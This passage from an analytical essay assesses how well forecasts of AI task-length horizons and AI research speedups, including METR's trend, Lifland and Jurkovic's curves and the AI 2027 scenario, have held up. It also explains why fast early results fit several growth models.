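How well a forecast has done depends on the measure. On METR's tests, forecasts of slow growth have done worse than forecasts of fast growth. The 80% horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025. From there, METR's seven-month doubling time gives 49 minutes a year later, Lifland and Jurkovic's 4.5-month exponential gives about 95 minutes, and their accelerating curve gives about 115. Naam puts the actual horizon in early 2026 at four hours. METR had changed its tasks by then, but the gap is still large. Forecasts of an early plateau missed by even more.

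Slow forecasts also did worse on the pace of AI research. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, according to Zvi. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate of the speedup was about 2 times, though its plausible range started at 1.3.

The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction, with too steep a curve for task length. Its chart had AI completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months, but the latest reported horizon, for GPT-6 Astra, is about a working week. The overestimate was larger on real research tasks. If METR is right, though, the scenario was slightly too slow on AI's contribution to research. It is too early to score the forecast dates for superhuman coders, researchers or superintelligence.

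The AI Futures Project's revisions also don't show that its original forecast was wrong. The time-horizon model's first 80% interval for the arrival of a superhuman coder ran from 2025 to 2039, which includes every central date in the table of revisions. An interval this wide represents the uncertainty honestly, but it also makes the forecast hard to refute.

### What a run of fast results can show

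Supporters of AI 2027 have sometimes treated fast results as confirmation. In April 2025, Astral Codex Ten reported that the time horizons of OpenAI's newest models matched the faster curve that the AI Futures Project had predicted, not METR's trend of doubling every seven months. This was good evidence for a shorter doubling time, but almost none that doubling times would keep shrinking. The AI Futures Project later agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up was weak evidence for superexponential growth.

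If the first doubling takes four months, the accelerating curve is only about 30% above a plain exponential after one year, well within METR's usual margin of error. After two years, it is more than six times higher.

Results above both curves don't favour the steeper one either. The rise from 15 minutes to four hours in a year is four doublings, which is faster than Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve with their central inputs. But a plain exponential that doubles every three months fits those two points exactly, and so do many S curves with high ceilings.

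Even a well-designed forecasting question can have this limitation. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The threshold is clear, since the average growth rate would have to triple. But a single jump to triple the old rate would count as a yes, and so would a steadily accelerating curve. To distinguish them, forecasters would also have to predict how the rate changes within those two years, for example whether the second year brings more doublings than the first.
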